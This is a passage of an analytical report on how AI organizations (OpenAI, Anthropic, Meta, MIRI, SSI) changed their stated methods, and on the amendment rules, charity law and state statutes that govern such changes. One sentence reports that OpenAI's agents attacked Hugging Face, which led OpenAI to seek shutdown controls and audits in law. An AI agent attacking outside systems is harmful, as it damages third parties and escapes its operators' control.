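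People who mainly fear concentrated power value open weights because a release can't be recalled. When Meta closed its new models in April 2026, people who had already downloaded Llama kept it. A company's later management can change its charter or policies but can't undo a release, so people who rely on a published model don't need a court or attorney general to protect their access. Keeping models closed can also have effects that are hard to reverse, if one company becomes so powerful in the meantime that nobody can make it share.

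A promise to open every future model combines these features badly. The company can break the promise at any time, but each release that keeps it is permanent and involves a model whose abilities the company couldn't have known when it promised. Deciding model by model is safer, especially if the developer first offers each model as a service, which it can still withdraw. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launching it, which gave outsiders some time to find out what the model could do.

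But Meta didn't make full use of the interval. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. Meta published detailed results in a model card, but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". Releasing a closed model before its full report is a minor annoyance, because the company can still withdraw the model if a reader finds a serious error in the report. Meta could not withdraw Muse Spark Open after releasing its weights.

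## Research organizations that changed method: MIRI and Safe Superintelligence

Most of the companies that dropped a promised method stood to profit from dropping it, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they had changed their minds or given in to commercial pressure. Two organizations with little or nothing to sell offer a useful comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity in Berkeley, California, has changed its methods repeatedly since 2000 and once reversed its purpose. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, has so far kept to the unusual plan it announced in 2024.

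### A charity that reversed its purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong after looking into it, and around 2003 the organization turned to the alignment problem.

| Period | Main effort | MIRI's reason for it |
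|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Build smarter-than-human AI quickly | Greater intelligence would bring greater morality |
| About 2003 to 2012 | Alignment and, from about 2006, building a community concerned with such risks | Intelligence doesn't guarantee good values |
| 2013 to 2017 | Published mathematical research | The young field of alignment needed a good start |
| 2017 to 2020 | New research using software, mostly private from 2018 | Engineers could speed up the work |
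| 2020 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan | The 2017 research had disappointed |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication | Research was too slow, and the public had begun to listen |

MIRI now says its goal has always been to make the long-term future go well. By that account, building AI quickly was only a mistaken means. But someone who donated in 2001 so that MIRI would build AI could fairly say that its end had changed. An organization that states its end broadly enough can make almost any reversal look like a change of means.

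MIRI's later statements of purpose also vary. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI's goal had for many years been to resolve "fundamental confusions around alignment and intelligence". *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* gives the mission as addressing the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI. An organization that closed its research department could remain faithful to the second purpose but not the first.

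### Private research

Before 2018, supporters had a fair amount of public information for judging MIRI's work. MIRI had published a research agenda in 2014 and papers after that, and it publicly forecast its own progress. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant took over predicting the year's progress, dividing the work into five areas. Donors could compare the predictions with the results at the end of the year.

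That November Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced that most research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

Soares argued in part that publishing could be dangerous, because the basic concepts MIRI was looking for, which would let people think clearly about what an AI system is aiming at, might also help someone build a more powerful system. He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for an answer, which guards against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor can publish without worry. Probability theory isn't enough by itself to recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers found methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which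 of the two a new idea would resemble, and it might take years to find out.

He also argued that secrecy helped researchers think. Those who knew their results would become public tended to avoid any idea that might turn out to be dangerous, and he thought the ideas they avoided might include most of the insights they needed. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few outsiders had shown much interest in what MIRI had already published.

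MIRI had no product to protect, so its worry about danger is hard to dismiss as a cover for commercial secrecy. OpenAI cited a similar worry, along with competition, when it withheld the details of GPT-4. MIRI's example shows that people with nothing to sell can want secrecy because of danger, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was sincere.

Soares and his colleagues did have another kind of interest. He listed freedom from "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences" as one advantage. Anyone who wants a research charity to be accountable wants it to face some of that pressure.

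Funding also influenced the decision. Soares acknowledged the policy's drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less criticism from other scientists, and would leave prospective donors less able to judge whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 funding was less of a constraint, so MIRI had less need to explain its work.

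MIRI's winter fundraiser began within days after the announcement, so donors had fair warning of the secrecy. MIRI (2018) reported that 345 people gave $946,981, which passed its first target of $500,000 but fell short of its second, $1.2 million. Nobody can say how much the secrecy reduced donations without knowing what donors would have given to a more open MIRI.

### What supporters could check

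Soares described the private work only in outline. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which makes millions of small adjustments to a network's numbers and produces a system that is very hard to understand. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand from the start. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. "None of us expect this research to die soon," Soares wrote.

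The project lasted about two years. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but admitted it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could pay off.

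Outsiders had seen neither the progress nor the failure. They could see that MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and they could read the papers it chose to release. MIRI singled out its work on Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. But MIRI cautioned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so donors couldn't use these papers to judge the rest.

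Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. The cause matters to anyone deciding what to fund next. If the execution was at fault, another team should perhaps try the same idea, but a flaw in the theory would be a reason for everyone to drop it. Other researchers might have helped find the cause if they had been able to read the work.

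MIRI deserves credit for reporting the failure, since nobody outside could have exposed it. It wasn't short of money. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, had given it $4.38 million that year, more than two-thirds of the contributions MIRI listed. A funder of that size can ask for a private explanation. Smaller donors had less influence than usual. They judge a charity mainly by refusing its requests for money, and MIRI made few that year. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and told them it would make its case when its plans were more solid.

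### The turn to policy

In 2018 Soares said that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make progress on alignment research. He argued that plenty of other people were already doing outreach and that MIRI was better suited to research. Less than six years later, MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its top priority was "broad public communication and policy change".

MIRI's founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as they could. The charity later became more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Events in 2023 influenced both judgments. GPT-4 was more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and politicians and the public took warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. *MIRI 2024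 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that MIRI would try to persuade the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide.

This looks like an honest change of mind. MIRI had no customers to please, and it was giving up the kind of work it had recruited many of its staff to do. One of them disagreed in the announcement itself, arguing that MIRI could still contribute most through research in the longer run. The episode should make critics of AI companies a little more careful, because it shows that an organization can abandon its main method, and contradict what it wrote a few years earlier, without any commercial motive. Each time, MIRI admitted that the old method had failed or that its view had changed, which several of the companies did not do.

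MIRI's legal form limited its use of the new method. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organization, the usual type of American charity, which pays no income tax but may do only limited lobbying. When an online forum user called Roko asked in 2024 what MIRI was actually doing, a member of its communications staff replied that this status limited its work in Washington. The founders set up the charity to build AI and presumably did not have lobbying in mind.

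Supporters can now see more of MIRI's work, because essays meant to persuade the public have to be published. Judging whether those essays bring an international agreement any closer is much harder. Donors who disliked the change couldn't have stopped it quickly, because at the end of 2024 MIRI had enough in reserve to operate for about two years.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever made a more rigid commitment. In June 2024, SSI's website described the company as a laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reported Sutskever's statement that it would build no other products on the way. Fortune (2024) quoted the founders' promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and contrasted the new company with OpenAI, which had taken on investors and then loosened its structure to suit them.

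SSI's plan is meant to guard against commercial distraction. A company with customers has to keep releasing new versions, which takes staff and computers away from slower work on safety. A company that sells nothing until it has built safe superintelligence can, in SSI's phrase, "scale in peace". This commitment to a specific means is easy to check, because anyone would notice if SSI released a product such as a chatbot.

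The commitment on safety is far vaguer. SSI plans to advance its systems' capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but it doesn't explain how anyone would measure this. Sutskever said he meant safety as in "nuclear safety", rather than the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, so his concern is catastrophes. Nuclear plants have inspectors who don't work for the operator, but SSI's statement includes no similar arrangement.

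OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is also a serious objection to SSI's plan itself. If SSI follows that plan literally, the first system it releases to the public will be the most dangerous one it ever builds.

Sutskever has since accepted part of this. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in staying out of the market but gave two reasons SSI might change its plan: superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and he saw value in having powerful AI out in the world where it could affect people. He added that even a "straight shot" could involve gradual deployment. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, counted this remark among the few reasons to expect an early release.

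Gradual deployment needn't break the 2024 commitment. If SSI finished a superintelligence and then gave it to a few users at a time, it would still have one product. Selling a weaker model to pay for the wait would break the commitment. Of Sutskever's two reasons, the value of letting people encounter powerful AI is an argument about how to reach a safe outcome. The other, a long wait, is mostly a practical difficulty, which soon becomes financial for a company with no revenue.

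### SSI in 2026

SSI has kept its plan so far. FutureSearch reported that, as of November 14, 2026, SSI had released no model, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, and estimated a 5% chance that it would release any of these by the end of the year.

SSI has had chances to do something else. It raised $1 billion in September 2024. In July 2025, after co-founder Daniel Gross left, Sutskever took over as chief executive and turned away would-be buyers. "We are flattered by their attention but are focused on seeing our work through," he wrote in SSI's *Updates* (2025). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made a "substantial investment" in SSI (Nvidia, 2026), which eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* (2026) gave as a reported $5 billion. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said the deal would let it use ten times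 as much computing power within a year, because its research was now "worth scaling". The article gave SSI's valuation as $32 billion.

Investors may be getting impatient all the same. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said a first model would appear within days, but none appeared.

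This is modest evidence that a company can keep to a fixed method when its investors would like something else. But SSI has raised a total of about $8 billion, so it has been able to afford to wait. Keeping to its method will be harder if it spends all that money on the larger computers before it has a superintelligence to sell. OpenAI also found its early methods easy to keep until it needed much more capital.

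Outsiders also can't tell how much restraint the silence has required, because a laboratory that declines to sell an excellent model looks the same to them as one with nothing worth selling.

### Accountable to whom

Both organizations have been free to choose their research methods, and each answers mainly to its funders. MIRI's donors can't share in any profits, so they have little reason to push it toward a product. They can stop giving, but when MIRI kept its research private, most of them had only its word to help them decide whether they should. MIRI could have kept its results secret but continued to publish forecasts, and had an outside mathematician, sworn to confidentiality, report each year on how those forecasts had turned out.

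SSI's funders are investors, who hope to be repaid. The launch statement describes them as "aligned" with the goal, and some may well be, but if they become worried about their money, they would most naturally demand a product. They would have much less reason to demand proof that safety is ahead of capability. Meanwhile, the public, which would bear most of the harm from an unsafe superintelligence, learns about SSI from short notices on its website and from rumors.

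California's transparency law may not fill the gap, because its duty to publish and follow a safety framework depends on a developer's revenue. SSI has no revenue, so as long as it sells nothing, it appears to be exempt, however powerful its models become.

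## Who can change the text: amendment rules compared

An amendment rule determines who may change a text, whose consent they need and what notice they must give, so it matters most when an organization wants to drop a promise. MIRI's leaders changed its methods without needing anyone outside to agree, and most AI companies can change most of what they publish in the same way.

The table compares the texts from the earlier cases and adds the safety frameworks that California requires. For the two companies' certificates, it combines their own terms with Delaware's default rules and, for Anthropic, the federal rules for listed companies.

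| Text | Who proposes a change | Who must consent | Notice | Duty to give reasons | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | No rule | No rule | None | None | Attorneys general, in part |
| OpenAI's April 2026 principles | No rule | No rule | None in advance | Yes | No one |
| OpenAI company's certificate | Company's board | Shareholders, plus the Foundation for the mission | 21 days to California's Attorney General for the mission | Material facts, to the Attorney General | Attorneys general; larger shareholders |
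| Anthropic's RSP | Chief executive and responsible officer | Board, after consulting the trust | Publication by the effective date | None, but a changelog records differences | Anthropic itself |
| Anthropic's certificate | Board | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | To shareholders | Brief reasons, to shareholders | Larger shareholders |
| Trust's right to elect most of Anthropic's board | Board, if by amending the certificate | The trust, unless others override it | To shareholders | Brief reasons, to shareholders | The trust |
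| Google's AI Principles | Google | Google | None | None | No one |
| Framework under California law | Developer | Developer | Publication within 30 days after the change | Yes | California's Attorney General |

### Permission, notice and reasons

OpenAI says it developed its Charter over two years with feedback from people inside and outside the organization, and expects the Charter to guide it throughout the development of AGI. But the Charter has no amendment clause, so OpenAI did not commit to consulting anyone before rewriting it. Nobody is responsible for updating it either, which may be one reason it still describes OpenAI's publishing habits of 2018.

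Google's principles have no amendment clause, and the company replaced them in 2025. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's April 2026 principles. He could keep that promise with a short post after the fact, but he would at least have to explain to readers why the principles changed.

Anthropic has a more elaborate rule for amending its RSP but hasn't promised to give reasons for changes. It must record how each version differs from the last, and in practice it usually explains the changes too. The changelog includes reasons for most of the changes in version 2.0, but the entry for version 3.0, which ended the pause pledge, has only two sentences and a link to a separate explanation.

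Anthropic set a more interesting standard for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety goals it grades itself on. It may revise the goals, but it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. Its Risk Reports must cover any changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed. The standard is hard to enforce, since people who have missed a goal have usually learned something that could justify changing it. Still, Anthropic is the only company in the table that has identified the kind of amendment outsiders should be most suspicious of.

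OpenAI owes its most demanding notice to a regulator. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires 21 days' notice of a change in the company's mission. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't begin if OpenAI sends a vague letter. That period gives the Attorney General's staff some time to hire an expert and prepare a lawsuit.

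The memorandum protects some terms better than others. The Foundation's approval right and the 21-day notice requirement clearly cover the article on public benefit in the company's certificate. The certificate also contains the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security, but the memorandum doesn't specify which article contains it. If the rule is in a different article, OpenAI might be able to weaken it without the Foundation's approval or 21 days' notice, although the Foundation could still replace the directors who proposed the change. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to its safety committee's authority, but with no minimum number of days.

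The Foundation's consent is a weaker check than it looks, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that would be asking for it. The Attorney General is independent of both boards but only has a right to be notified. The agreement can also change if both parties are willing. A Harvard paper examined the two companies' governance, and Fortune (2026) quoted one of its authors as saying "it wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked for modifications because its structure was depressing its share price. The memorandum doesn't require a public hearing before the Attorney General agrees to a change.

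### Purposes and methods in charity law

Courts have dealt for centuries with charitable gifts whose conditions became outdated after the donor died. American charity law separates a gift's purpose from the methods of administering it, and makes the purpose much harder to change.

To change its purpose, a charity usually asks a court to apply the doctrine of cy pres ("as near as possible"). The charity must show that the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, or, in many states, wasteful. The court then picks a new purpose close to the old one. Courts traditionally also looked for evidence that the donor intended to do good in general, not just to fund the particular project, though many modern statutes presume that intent.

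The classic American case is *Jackson v. Phillips*. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and help end it. He died in 1861, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, while his will was still in litigation. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts declined to give the money to his relatives and directed it toward educating freed people.

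A charity can ask a court for equitable deviation to change a method. It must show that circumstances the donor didn't anticipate have made one of the terms an obstacle, and that departing from the term would further the purpose. Older decisions applied a stricter test, which required showing that obeying the term would defeat or substantially impair the purpose.

The best-known recent example is the Barnes Foundation. Albert Barnes left an art collection in a gallery outside Philadelphia and directed that the paintings stay exactly where he had hung them. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money. Three larger charities offered to help it raise $150 million if it moved into the city and enlarged its board. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge, Stanley Ott, allowed the move. He treated art education as the purpose and the location as a method. After hearing evidence on the alternatives, he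 concluded that nothing less drastic would rescue the foundation.

OpenAI was in a similar position in 2024, when investors made their money conditional on a change of structure. But OpenAI made its case privately to two attorneys general, whereas the Barnes Foundation had to prove in open court that it had no milder option, against opponents who thought the building was part of what Barnes had created.

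The line between purpose and method depends largely on what the founders wrote. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California charity wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The appeals court held that this would change the charity's purpose and not just its method, even though clinics also provide health care, because the articles of incorporation made running a hospital the purpose. The founders had written what many people would call a means into the charity's statement of purpose, and OpenAI did something similar in the purpose clause of its 2015 certificate.

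Cy pres requires more than showing that money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left shares in an oil company for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest in California, and after her death their value rose to several hundred million dollars. The foundation in charge argued that it could do far more good by spending some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a California court refused, because spending it in Marin was still practicable.

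OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, so its board has more freedom to amend its founding document than a trustee would. But a charity generally can't redirect assets raised for one purpose to another by changing its certificate. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that nonprofit control over AGI was so important to OpenAI's mission that removing it would violate the nonprofit's special duty to its beneficiaries.

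Treating nonprofit control as part of OpenAI's purpose would make it very hard to remove. OpenAI would have had to show that keeping it was close to impossible, and the company has since shown it can raise money with the nonprofit still in control. If control was only a method, OpenAI needed to show that the unforeseen cost of computing had made it an obstacle and that removing it would help the mission. That argument is easier to make, though far from certain to succeed. The attorneys general reached their settlement without asking a court to decide whether control was part of the purpose or only a method.

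### Amending or giving up a public benefit

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can change its purpose without going to court. The board proposes an amendment to the certificate of incorporation, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Until 2020, the statute required two-thirds of the shares to change or drop the stated benefit, but the legislature removed that rule, and a company can now stop being a PBC by the ordinary vote. A Delaware company can therefore abandon its stated benefit to humanity with less outside scrutiny than the Barnes Foundation faced when it moved its paintings.

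The statute does little to discourage companies from amending their stated public benefit. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance that benefit against profit only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Such a suit could enforce the current purpose, but it wouldn't prevent a properly approved amendment. Anthropic reworded its stated benefit by amendment sometime after 2021.

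Drafters can add protection of their own, as OpenAI did by requiring the Foundation's approval as well as the shareholders' vote. A certificate could also restore the old two-thirds threshold or set a higher one.

A stock market listing adds another safeguard, though it is meant to protect investors. When a listed company asks shareholders to approve an amendment to its certificate, federal rules require it to state its reasons briefly. Listing its shares therefore legally requires Anthropic to explain a change to its certificate, but its own policy doesn't require it to explain a change to the RSP.

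Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic has promised to report annually and publicly, beginning with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report, which closes with a commentary by the trustees, divides the company's purpose into five "pillars", such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice "backstopped by law". The pillars give readers a more definite standard than "the long-term benefit of humanity", but they aren't part of the certificate, so Anthropic can revise them without a shareholder vote.

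Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as that state's version of a public benefit corporation, but the company had ended that status by May 2024. The change drew little attention until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025. By then, Musk had been suing OpenAI in federal court for a year over its departure from its founding promises. In a closely held company, the people who want to drop the public benefit may also hold most of the votes, so even a high voting threshold might not have stopped the change.

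### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) partly because PBC status only permits directors to weigh the public benefit. Anthropic says in its description of the trust that this status gives its board "legal latitude". The trust is supposed to make the board use that latitude by choosing most of the directors. How much this protects the company's purpose depends on who can change the trust.

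Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its stock market listing, describes several classes of shares with different voting powers. Through the single Class T share, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it generally has no vote on other matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders receives the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Public investors buy Class A shares, and employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

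Under Delaware's default procedure, Anthropic's board would first have to propose any change to the company's stated benefit, so at least some of the trust's directors would probably have to support it. The founders could then approve the change with their one Class F share, however public investors voted. While that share exists, the trust's directors and the founders can each block a change, and public investors can neither block one nor force one through.

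The founders' veto may eventually rest with very few people. A majority of the remaining founders decides how the Class F share votes, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share disappears only after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. With three founders left, any two who agreed could cast 50.1% of the votes. If the founders deadlock, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The trust's share has no expiry date.

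The trust has less influence over daily business than its share of the board might suggest. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They therefore act mainly through the directors they choose. They also have some specific rights. Before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic had to tell them in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model.

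The trust also has to fill its board seats to hold a majority. As of October 7, one of its four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties.

People have argued since 2023 about whether anyone can overrule the trustees. Delaware law ordinarily gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would weaken its rights, so the trust could veto such a change to its Class T share. An opponent would do better to change the trust itself. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that large enough majorities of its shareholders could do that without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said the required majorities would rise as the trust's powers phased in, because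 experience should reduce the need for corrections.

Anthropic didn't publish the voting thresholds for shareholders to override its trustees. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found some of them in a certificate obtained from the state of Delaware, which required 85% of the voting power or supermajorities of particular classes of shares. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust. By October, loops could find no way in the amended certificate for shareholders to override the trustees, and presumed that the power was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

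*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the new arrangement is better in one respect, because outside investors, who have the most to gain from removing a body that might put safety ahead of profit, can't do it by themselves. But the founders are also the company's senior managers, and the trust exists partly to supervise them. Employees may be a real check on the founders, as OpenAI's staff were on its board in 2023, but they also own a lot of stock.

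The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In October they were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters for amendments to the RSP because distinguishing an outdated test from an inconvenient one takes technical knowledge. The board only has to consult the trustees on such amendments, although they could replace directors who ignored them.

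### Frameworks that bind until the company changes them

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, attaches legal consequences to a company's own rules. A developer must explain in its framework, among other things, how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects model weights from theft, responds to safety incidents and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses the content and can change it, but must review the framework at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

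The framework therefore binds a developer only until the developer changes it. Suppose a company's framework requires outside experts to test every new model for two weeks before release. If the company releases a model after one week of testing, the Attorney General can sue. If on June 1 it shortens the required testing to one week, and it releases the model on June 9, it has probably complied, and it can wait until July 1 to publish the change. Waiting carries some risk, because the law also forbids misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, and the old version would still be on its website.

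The duty to publish a justification is the law's main restraint on such changes. The Attorney General can act if a company publishes no justification, but the statute sets no standard for a good one, so "Our competitors test for one week" might be enough. A company that loosened its rules just before a release would still have to publish its reason, and journalists and its own staff could compare that reason with the timing.

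The law may also encourage companies to promise less. Since violating a framework can bring a fine and violating a voluntary policy usually can't, a cautious lawyer would put modest promises in the framework and ambitious ones elsewhere. Anthropic already keeps its RSP separate from its compliance documents, though it attributes this to the statute and the policy defining catastrophic risk differently. California's definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the RSP addresses threats to human survival or global stability.

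New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. After negotiations with the governor, its sponsors brought it close to California's law, including its rules on the frameworks that companies write for themselves. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

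The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company couldn't have removed that rule by rewriting its own framework, but the rule was dropped during negotiations. A developer has since pushed for some fixed requirements itself. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to Senate Bill 53, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

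### Lessons from national constitutions

Countries have tried many more amendment rules than AI companies have. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that a typical one lasts only 19 years. They found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed, and written and maintained by more groups.

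The finding about amendment makes sense if a country that can't easily amend the part of its constitution that has stopped working may have to replace the whole text. The finding about detail is more surprising, because a detailed text has more that can go out of date. The book's explanation is that groups bargaining over details have to settle their disagreements openly, and then have a stake in keeping the text current. The US Constitution is the famous exception. It is short and very hard to amend, but it is still in force, partly because judges have kept reinterpreting it.

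These are correlations, and a country with calm politics might write flexible amendment rules and also keep its constitution for reasons unrelated to those rules. The study compared constitutions across many political and economic conditions to reduce this problem, but it couldn't assign amendment rules to countries at random. It also measured how long constitutions lasted, and a bad constitution can last a long time.

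The results are even harder to apply to companies, because flexibility in the study mostly means that several groups can agree on a change fairly easily, while at most AI companies one group can make the change alone. Even an easily amended constitution usually requires a legislative vote, often a supermajority, and the opposition can argue against the change beforehand. Anthropic's board can amend the RSP without facing any opponent, and Google needed no outsider's vote to replace its principles.

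A document's survival is also a poor measure of whether a company has kept its promises. The RSP is detailed and easy to amend, as the study would recommend. It has lasted through nine versions in under three years, but its pledge to pause has not. OpenAI's Charter is short and has no amendment rule, yet its wording still stands after eight years, largely because OpenAI has been able to depart from it without amending it.

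## What the cases show about fixing ends and fixing means

Amendment rules explain how organizations could drop their promised methods, but not why they wanted to or whether they were right to do so. The table compares the seven cases on what changed, whether the organization's stated reason fits the timing, whether its end stayed the same, and who was left worse off.

| Case | What changed | Does the stated reason fit the timing? | Did the end stay fixed? | Who bore the cost |
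|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's openness | Threat model, then competition | Well for GPT-2, less well for GPT-4 | Yes | Outside researchers; staff who joined for it |
| OpenAI's nonprofit form | Money, then politics | Yes for admitting investors, no for ending nonprofit control | Reworded and weakened | The public; early donors |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Threat model; number of rivals | OpenAI gave no reason | Yes | Nobody so far |
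| Anthropic's pause pledge | Competition, politics, difficulty of the safeguards | Partly | Yes | People who relied on it |
| Bans on weapons and surveillance | Politics and military demand | Google: yes for weapons, no for surveillance | Yes | Google: people the ban protected. Anthropic: itself |
| Open weights | Meta: competition and money. Moonshot: danger of hacking | Meta: poorly. Moonshot: yes | Yes | Developers who had built on Llama |
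| MIRI and SSI | MIRI: threat model and research results. SSI: nothing yet | MIRI: yes | MIRI reversed its end around 2003 | MIRI's researchers and donors |

### Reasons, timing and costs

A new view of the danger is almost enough to explain MIRI's changes, since nobody was offering the charity money to give up its mathematical research. At the companies, competition or money also played a part. These motives are hard to separate from safety concerns because rivals are part of the danger. When Anthropic argued against pausing unilaterally, for example, it described both a risk to the world and a risk to its own business.

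Timing gives some evidence of whether safety is the real reason for a change. A company motivated by safety should become more cautious as the danger becomes clearer, but Meta's changes came in nearly the opposite order. Anthropic's timing fits two explanations equally well, because a promise that is about to become very burdensome is one that an honest company might discover is unworkable and a less honest company would want to drop.

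An organization's reason for a change is more convincing when the change requires a sacrifice. MIRI gave up the work it was known for, and OpenAI's training pauses delayed its products. But such decisions are uncommon among the cases, and outsiders usually have to judge a reason that suits the company giving it.

In most of the cases the stated end survived a change of method, largely because it was broad enough to fit both the old method and the new one. Meta, for example, can put AI in everybody's hands with open weights or with a free chatbot. The end's survival is therefore weaker evidence for charters that fix only the end than it first appears. The only clear case of a stated end blocking an organization's plan came in 2025, when OpenAI backed down from removing nonprofit control, and that took two attorneys general with the legal power to enforce a charity's purpose. Anthropic's leaders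 also cited their company's purpose when they refused the Pentagon's terms, but no rule would have stopped them from signing.

The people who changed a method rarely suffered for it. By the time they changed it, researchers had taken jobs, donors had given money and programmers had built products, all partly because of the earlier promise. They couldn't easily undo those decisions, and the organization no longer needed the promise to persuade them.

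### Why good plans get abandoned

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains how this happens even to people with good intentions. Suppose it would be best for a country if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will build no levees there. Once houses exist, protecting them is the best remaining choice, so the government will build the levees after all. People foresee this and build the houses. If the government had been unable to change its mind, the land would have stayed empty and needed no levees.

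Their main example was inflation. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect, so it is always tempted to. But people come to expect the higher inflation, and the country ends up with rising prices and no less unemployment.

The simplest version of their model has two periods. Tomorrow's policy affects what happens tomorrow, but it also affects what people do today, because they try to predict it. By the time tomorrow arrives, people have already acted, so a policymaker who then does whatever is best ignores the policy's effect on their earlier behavior. Choosing step by step works as well as a binding plan only if tomorrow's policy doesn't influence what people do today, or if what they do today doesn't affect the policymaker's goal.

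This is a serious problem for a charter that fixes only an end. Kydland and Prescott assumed that the goal was "agreed-upon" and "fixed" and that the policymaker knew the effects of each policy. The policymaker kept to the goal throughout and still did worse by pursuing it sensibly at every step.

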